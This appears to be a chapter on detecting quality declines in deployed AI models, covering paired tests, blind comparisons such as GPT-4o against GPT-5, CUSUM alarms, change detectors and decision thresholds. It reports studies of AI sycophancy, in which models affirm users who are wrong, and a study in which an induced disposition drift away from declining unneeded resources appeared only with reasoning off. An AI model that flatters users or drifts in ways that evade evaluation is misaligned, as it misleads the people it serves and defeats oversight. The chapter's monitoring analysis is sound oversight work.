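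These figures are reliable only if they are based on enough outputs. If individual ratings typically vary by 0.8 points around their average, then with 25 old outputs and 25 new ones the estimated change in quality has a standard error of about 0.23, which is too large for the overseer to tell the three rows apart. With 200 of each, the standard error is 0.08, and the overseer would probably detect a real fall of 0.2. Using the same requests in both months also makes the estimate more precise, as in any paired test.

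The old outputs must be a random sample of what the system produced in January and must not reveal their age by mentioning old news. The method also assumes that a change in raters' standards affects old and new outputs equally. If raters have grown tired of a phrase that only the old version used, they will mark the old outputs down for it, and a real decline in some other respect will look smaller than it is. Rating each named quality separately makes this easier to spot.

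Old outputs can become irreplaceable. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the newest fixed copy the company has offered dates from November 2024, and no fixed copy exists of the later version people were using when they protested. Anyone comparing a new model with that version now has only saved conversations to work from.

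### Votes that reward flattery

People who rate a model without knowing its name can still be swayed by its flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who got the affirming model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality, so an overseer who relied on those ratings would have judged the more harmful version to be better.

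People also choose flattery when they can compare it with something else. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled versions of a model, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

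People don't always vote for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as it is when the user is right.

The overseer therefore needs requests in which agreeing would be a mistake. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post chosen. On average, 11 AI models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The verdicts reflect the norms of the forum's members, but an overseer can use requests like these to measure and track sycophancy. Using raters who did not write the request also helps, since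 they have less reason to enjoy praise meant for the writer.

### Votes that follow style

Presentation also affects votes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA on 116 models. They estimated how several features of an answer were related to its chance of winning, controlling for the model that wrote it. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in the use of bold type was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same difference in variety of vocabulary with 17%. In an otherwise even contest, these differences would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively.

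Such small effects can add up. When the researchers adjusted for all the features together, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking. Length can matter too. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that in another arena, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes.

Not all of this is bias, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold type can make it easier to follow. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that their adjusted ranking measured capability better than the raw one, and they recommend publishing both. An overseer comparing two versions can likewise report both results. If the new version loses overall but does as well as the old one in pairs of similar length and layout, raters may be reacting mainly to its presentation. Whether that counts as a decline depends on whether the presentation was useful to them.

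### Losses that appear over weeks

Some harms can't be seen in any single exchange. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI model, or to none. Those with a model had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as relationships and habits.

After each session, people with the sycophantic model reported feeling more understood than the others did and found the conversations more helpful. Over the three weeks, though, they were less satisfied with their dealings with real people than those with the neutral model (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in how much time people spent with others. Still, ratings after each session would have favoured the sycophantic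 model, even though it did worse on the longer measure.

OpenAI acknowledged the same problem in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), writing that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. To detect slow losses, an overseer has to randomly assign people to the old or new version for several weeks and measure something other than whether they liked it. This requires keeping the old version working, because people can't converse with stored outputs.

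### Raters who cannot see the error

Raters can judge only what they notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning tried to repair two programs, each with four deliberate mistakes. They used one chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and another that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the agreeable one, yet rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The study is small, but its design suggests measuring how people perform on the task as well as what they think of the help.

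Medical advice raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that members of the public rated inaccurate answers from an AI model about as highly as answers from doctors. Today's models are much stronger, but the finding is about the readers, who could not tell accurate answers from ones that only sounded plausible.

An overseer can ask ordinary users about tone and clarity, and specialists about accuracy. Specialists need checking too, and one way is to plant errors and see whether they object. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who were reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts gave the planted errors an average agreement score of 2.73, against 3.85 for correct assessments, so they noticed many of the errors. If raters miss most of the planted errors, their failure to find errors in the new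 version is not reassuring.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Many users protested that the new model was cold, robotic and less creative, and the company restored GPT-4o as an option about a day later. Ordinary benchmarks do not cover these qualities, but programmers could still use both models, so outsiders were able to compare them blind.

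The most careful comparison came from Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers and paid for this study itself. Its 490 paid raters held 850 conversations on subjects such as sensitive life advice and everyday frustrations. In each conversation, the rater wrote a request and judged two unlabelled answers. Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties.

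Surge AI calls this a clear preference, which is too strong. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won by roughly 408 to 366. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in eight. Some raters also judged more than one conversation, which makes the evidence a little weaker.

When raters judged named qualities, they found some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's, a difference much too large to be chance. They flagged more than half of each model's answers as robotic, but GPT-5's more often. They sometimes found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent, while GPT-5 was better at inviting the user to say more. So the users who missed GPT-4o's warmth were describing a real difference, although GPT-5 had improved in other ways.

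A second test seemed to show the opposite. An anonymous developer built a website where anyone could vote between unlabelled answers from the two models, and VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. People chose whether to post, so that majority is weak evidence. The site covered technical problems as well as creative writing. Its developer had also told both models to answer briefly and without formatting so that voters would not recognize them, but this also removed some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

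Neither test could detect a fault in ChatGPT's automatic switch, which chose a model for each request. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the switch had been broken for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted by Willison). Both tests bypassed the switch by using a fixed version of GPT-5, so someone who complained on launch day could have been right about ChatGPT even if GPT-5 had won every blind vote.

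The dispute returned in early 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran three models through 14 scripted conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score every reply out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5-mini scored higher for recognizing a crisis (9.20 to 8.41) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 to 9.70).

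Keeman and Keeman's evidence does not establish their conclusion that the users had misdiagnosed what they lost. Nobody checked the AI judge's scores against human ones, and the scoring system is a product of the first author's company. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the version of GPT-5 that Surge AI's raters judged, and the empathy scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to appear. The researchers had also instructed every model to "be warm", which could have reduced the difference that users complained about. Surge AI's human raters, who gave no such instruction, did find a difference.

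*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that protesting users objected not only to the answers but also to losing, without notice, a tool they had built their work around, and to having no say in which model they used. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A blind comparison cannot measure that loss, because participants are not told which model they are using.

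## Setting alarms and deciding when to act

An overseer usually runs a paired test or a blind comparison after someone raises a suspicion. To catch faults that nobody reports, the overseer needs continuous measurements and a rule for when a bad result deserves attention. The overseer must then weigh alarms, complaints and test results together, and often act before the evidence is complete.

### A baseline and a limit

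Suppose an overseer gives an AI model 400 tasks every day, drawn at random from a large pool. While the model is known to be working well, it solves a baseline of 80% of them on average. Chance alone gives the daily score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400), or 2 percentage points. A control chart compares each day's score with a control limit, usually three standard deviations from the baseline. Here the limit is 74%, and any score below it raises an alarm.

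If nothing has changed, a score that low occurs on 0.135% of days, which causes one false alarm every 741 days on average. A chart with limits on both sides raises twice as many, or one every 370 days, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*.

This kind of chart is slow to reveal small declines. If the model's true success rate falls to 77%, the average score is still 3 points above the limit, and it will take about two weeks before a score happens to fall below it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls from one day to the next:

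Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (baseline − scoreₙ) − *k*), starting from C₀ = 0.

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. The total never goes below zero, so a run of good days can't offset a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a decision limit, *h*. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift the overseer most wants to detect, and notes that a larger *h* means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

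In the run below, *k* is 1 point and *h* is 10 points. The model's true success rate falls from 80% to 77% on day 5.

| Day | Score | Shortfall minus *k* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 78 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 82 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 77 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 78 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 76 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 77 | +2 | 8 |
| 10 | 76 | +3 | 11 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth day of the decline, even though no single score was below 76%. That delay is typical for a fall of this size. The chart reacts this quickly without raising more false alarms. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, these settings give one false alarm every 465 days if the chart covers both rises and falls, or about one every 930 days if it covers only falls.

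The simple limit is better at catching sudden collapses. If the success rate dropped to 70% overnight, that day's score would almost certainly fall below 74%, while the running total would typically reach only 9. Using both therefore makes sense. Some declines are too small to be worth an alarm, so the statisticians Woodall and Faltin advise using a larger *k*, according to SigmaXL.

These figures depend on an accurate baseline. An overseer who calculates it from 16 days of scores will typically be wrong by about half a point. If the baseline is half a point too high, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every 140 days instead of every 930. If a fault was already present during those 16 days, its effects become part of the baseline, so the chart can't reveal it.

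### How many false alarms to expect

Most overseers track more than one number. Suppose they have twenty independent daily measures and investigate any that is significantly low at the 5% level. Even if nothing is wrong, they will average one false alarm a day (20 × 0.05). With a one-sided three-sigma limit, they will average 0.027 a day (20 × 0.00135), or about one every 37 days.

Even the stricter limit produces about ten false alarms a year. If real declines start in 5% of weeks, there are two or three a year, so about four alarms in five will be false even if the monitor catches every decline. A single alarm is therefore not proof of a decline, but the monitor is still useful because checking a dozen alarms a year is little work.

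Measures are often not independent. If the overseer calculates all twenty from the same set of answers, one unlucky set can lower many of them together. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters, so ten alarms on one morning may be barely stronger evidence than one.

### Tools that detect a change

Some researchers have built tools that only detect whether an AI model has changed. A method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2025 sends a model the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages.

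The researchers applied it every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is a model as served by one company. They counted a change only if the averages differed by more than 1 from one day to the next, which typically means probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 or more. The difference also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. A rule this strict is sensible because the monitoring covered some 375,000 endpoint-hours. If the differences followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would have given about 500 false alarms.

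The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or just under one per endpoint per year. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The method also does not show what changed or whether the answers got worse. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens. The researchers suggest using the alarms to trigger fuller tests. Hourly checks with this method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, while repeating a set of 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332.

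Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supply these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoided the problem by searching for prompts to which a model is about equally likely to respond with either of two first words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make it give one of them consistently. Their method sends five such prompts three times each. One prompt would not be enough, because a model that is still equally likely to give either word will give the same word all three times in a quarter of cases.

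In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the tool detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a newer model twice the size. That could easily have been an improvement for many users, so an overseer who learns that a model has changed still has to find out whether it got better or worse.

A detected change is still a good reason to repeat older tests. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had AI models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, only one of the models was still available under the same name. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but about four-fifths as strongly as before. Facchini recommends repeating such audits when the model changes, not at fixed intervals, and auditors could use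 a change detector that is cheap to run to find out when it has changed.

### Measuring whether a model has got worse

To learn whether a change is for the worse, the overseer has to measure something people care about. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test of a model's dispositions, such as whether it declines resources its task does not require and whether it accepts being shut down. A separate AI model classifies the answers.

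Kaplan asked each of 40 model setups the same questions twice to see how much the results varied when nothing had changed. On the questions about declining resources, the two sets of answers differed significantly for 2 of the 40 setups, the number expected from a 5% false-alarm rate. Few evaluators publish such a check, and without one nobody can tell whether a small drop reflects a real change.

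With 30 questions on each disposition, each asked in six wordings, the test could detect changes of about 3 to 11 points with 80% power, depending on the model and the disposition. Kaplan points out that an overseer who considers misses worse than false alarms should want higher power. Raising it from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more questions.

The test result also depended on whether the models reasoned before answering. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the model trained on harmful advice was only 1.2 points less likely to decline unnecessary resources, a difference that could be chance. With reasoning off, it was 30 points less likely. An overseer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change, but a customer who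 turned reasoning off to save money might have encountered it immediately. Kaplan produced this change on purpose in a small open model, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates cause such changes.

An alarm is useless if the measure behind it doesn't reflect quality. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, from November 2026, gives an example. When GPT-4o-mini had to keep track of things such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, while the stability of its replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An alarm for falling stability would never have sounded, because a model can keep reasoning fluently and consistently from a wrong stock figure in its earlier replies.

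Failures of this kind may be common. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 AI failures documented in court papers, regulatory filings and company reports, and found that monitoring had given no sign of 53% of them. Failures that reach court are not a random sample, though, and problems that monitoring catches early may never become public.

Even with the right measure, one conversation contains too little evidence. The study gives a formula for the smallest drop in accuracy a monitor can detect. The results below are for a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power that averages accuracy over the last 20 answers of a model that is normally 80% accurate.

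| Conversations averaged together | Smallest detectable drop, one check | Smallest detectable drop, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

The last column is for a monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100, so each check needs a stricter limit to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. In practice, it is better to combine many users' conversations, as long as a single fault would affect them all.

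A monitor's false-alarm rate is also hard to establish. If an overseer runs the monitor on 12 conversations in which nothing is wrong and it never raises an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. The overseer would need 59 such conversations without an alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%.

### From a surge of complaints to a probability

Complaints are another imperfect alarm, and the overseer can combine them with a test by counting cases. Suppose, for illustration, that real declines start in 5% of weeks. Complaints surge in 80% of those weeks, and in 10% of the others because of publicity or chance. After each surge, the overseer runs a paired test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows the results over 1,000 weeks.

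| | Weeks with a real decline | Weeks without one | Chance that the decline is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Complaints surge | 40 | 95 | 29.6% |
| Surge, then a positive test (80% power) | 32 | 4.75 | 87.1% |
| Surge, then a negative test (80% power) | 8 | 90.25 | 8.1% |
| Surge, then a negative test (10% power) | 36 | 90.25 | 28.5% |

After a surge, a real decline is about six times as likely as before, but still less likely than not. A good test then largely settles whether quality has declined.

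The last row is for a test that barely measures the quality people are complaining about, such as a coding test run after complaints that a model has become curt. If such a test finds no decline, the probability of a real decline falls by only about one percentage point.

The calculation also depends heavily on the base rate. If real declines started in only 1% of weeks, the chance that a surge reflected one would be 7.5%. An overseer can estimate the base rate from a record of past faults, and should expect it to be higher in weeks when the system changes. But people complain more after a release even if nothing has got worse. Suppose that 20% of releases bring a real decline, and that complaints surge after 80% of those releases and 30% of the harmless ones. The chance that a surge reflects a real decline is then 40%. It would be 67% if complaints surged after only 10% of harmless releases.

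This reasoning holds only if the test provides separate evidence and isn't built from the complainants' own worst examples. It also gives all complaints equal weight, although specific, dated reports of the same unusual symptom should raise the probability more than the same number of vague ones.

Finally, there is no surge in 10 of the 50 weeks with a real decline. These declines are the reason to have automatic monitoring as well.

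### Matching the step to the evidence

Whether a 30% chance of decline justifies action depends on the action. Suppose a step costs *A* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the decline is real. If *p* is the probability that the decline is real, the step is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *A*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *A* ÷ *L*.

Suppose a real decline would do 100 units of harm if nobody acted, and any of these steps would prevent all of it.

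| Step | Cost | Worth taking if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Let users who complain switch back to the old version | 5 | 5% |
| Restore the old version for everyone during an investigation | 25 | 25% |
| Cancel the new version and rebuild it | 80 | 80% |

After a surge of complaints, the probability of a real decline is 29.6%, high enough that the overseer should restore the old version before any test result arrives. If a test with 80% power then comes back negative, the probability falls to 8.1% and the new version can return, though anyone still unhappy should be able to switch back. If the test has 10% power, a negative result lowers the probability only to 28.5%, so the old version should stay in place. The overseer should cancel the new version only after a positive result.

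Small steps are also often reversible, so the overseer can take one on weak evidence and undo it if better evidence counts against it. Anthropic, for instance, could easily have restored Claude Code's brevity instruction if the evidence against it had turned out to be due to chance. Withdrawing a medicine is harder to undo, and it also takes the medicine away from patients who do well on it.

Restoring an old version can bring back a security flaw that the new version fixed, or disrupt users who have already rebuilt their work around the new version. These harms belong in *A*.

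The potential harm also differs between uses. Bajaj proposes separate limits on acceptable failure for AI systems used for critical decisions, systems that serve customers, internal productivity tools and experiments. The same 8% chance of a decline could justify switching off a system that helps set drug doses but require no change to one that suggests meeting titles.

It helps to write these thresholds down before complaints arrive, because once they do, the people who built the new version have a motive to demand more proof, and those answering angry users have a motive to demand less.

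### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Overseers often resist a lower threshold because they fear that people who hear too many false warnings might ignore a true one. Meteorologists have found conflicting evidence on whether this happens with tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from tornado casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They concluded that issuing more warnings would not reduce casualties if it also meant more false alarms. Their data don't show whether the people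 killed or injured had ignored a warning.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during recent severe weather. Fewer people had taken protective action in counties where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. They estimate that an extra 10 percentage points of false alarms is associated with about 18% lower odds of acting, which would lower a 60% chance of acting to about 55%. People did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the real share was above half in most areas. It is unclear how people could lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they had not noticed, and the researchers urge caution about the result.

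A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States, who guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, while the true average was 87–88%. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action, and people who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken it.

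The two studies disagree by more than a lack of data would explain. The estimates and p-values that Lim and colleagues report imply that a 10-point increase in false alarms lowers the odds of acting by at most about 6%, well below the 18% in the earlier study. The samples differ in region and date, and both studies relied on people's own accounts of their actions. On this evidence, false alarms may somewhat reduce people's response to tornado warnings, but the effect is neither large nor consistent enough to justify suppressing warnings in general. Lim and colleagues also cite research by Ripberger and others in which missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the weather service.

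False alarms can still make individual people distrust warnings. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an emergency siren repeatedly sounded by mistake. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real before acting, because "I just don't trust it anymore."

Hospital alarms give more reason for concern. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites research in which 86–99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false and nurses in intensive care faced 150–400 alarms per patient per day. American regulators have attributed some deaths to the resulting "alarm fatigue". In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), one nurse said a person's threshold for alarms rises over time, and described a colleague who missed a patient's sudden fall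 in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. Interviews like these show that alarm fatigue can do harm, but they don't measure how often it does.

The share of false alarms also depends on what counts as false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites one study in which 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which 16.9% were properly triggered. A brief dip in a patient's oxygen level can be real and still need no response. Someone who counts such alarms as valid will find far fewer false alarms than someone who counts only alarms that require action as valid.

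The volume of alarms may explain much of the difference between the hospital and tornado findings. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, few enough for a family to take each one seriously. A nurse can hear hundreds of alarms in one shift, too many to investigate each one fully. No study here tests this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of findings. It also suggests that an overseer should worry more about whether staff have time to check each alarm than about the share of alarms that are false. Ten false alarms a year from twenty measures is closer to the tornado case, but with one a day, a small team could soon start closing alarms without reading them.

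Hospitals have had some success in reducing false alarms and alarm fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which both decreased after nurses learned to manage alarms, including by adjusting the settings for each patient. Written guidance seems to help less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. Improving alarms therefore seems more promising than urging people to pay attention to them.

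### What to tell the people who complained

People who report a decline are also more likely to keep reporting if they learn what happened to their last report. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, most people who understood what a false alarm was also volunteered an opinion on whether the warning had been justified, which suggests that explanations matter because people distinguish reasonable warnings from careless ones. The same distinction should apply to someone who reported a decline in good faith and was wrong.

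An overseer can give one of four verdicts, and each requires different evidence.

A decline is **confirmed** when investigators have reproduced the fault or a sound test has found a drop. The answer should then include the dates, the versions and settings affected, and roughly how many people had the problem. Users can't check the account against their own experience without start dates, which OpenAI left out for some of the Codex faults after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

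A report is **explained by another cause** when there is evidence that the cause operated in that case, such as Paul Calcraft's comparison of the BridgeBench scores. Naming a cause that could produce such reports, as the FDA did with Budeprion in 2008, is not enough.

**Not found by a test of stated power** means that a relevant test did not detect a decline. A good answer would be, "We compared this month's version with last month's on 1,000 coding tasks. We had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2.5 points and did not find one. We did not test long conversations."

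A report is **not yet tested** when nobody has measured the quality in question. Overseers may find this verdict embarrassing, but it would have been the right one for the 300 mg Budeprion tablet in 2007. It also applies when the only available test has little power to detect a change in the quality people are complaining about. Overseers should state what test would settle the matter and whether anyone plans to run it.

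Complaints that arrive together may need to be judged separately. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had got worse in March. But the fall in the BridgeBench score had another explanation, and Stella Laurenzo's claim of a decline in February had not yet been publicly tested.
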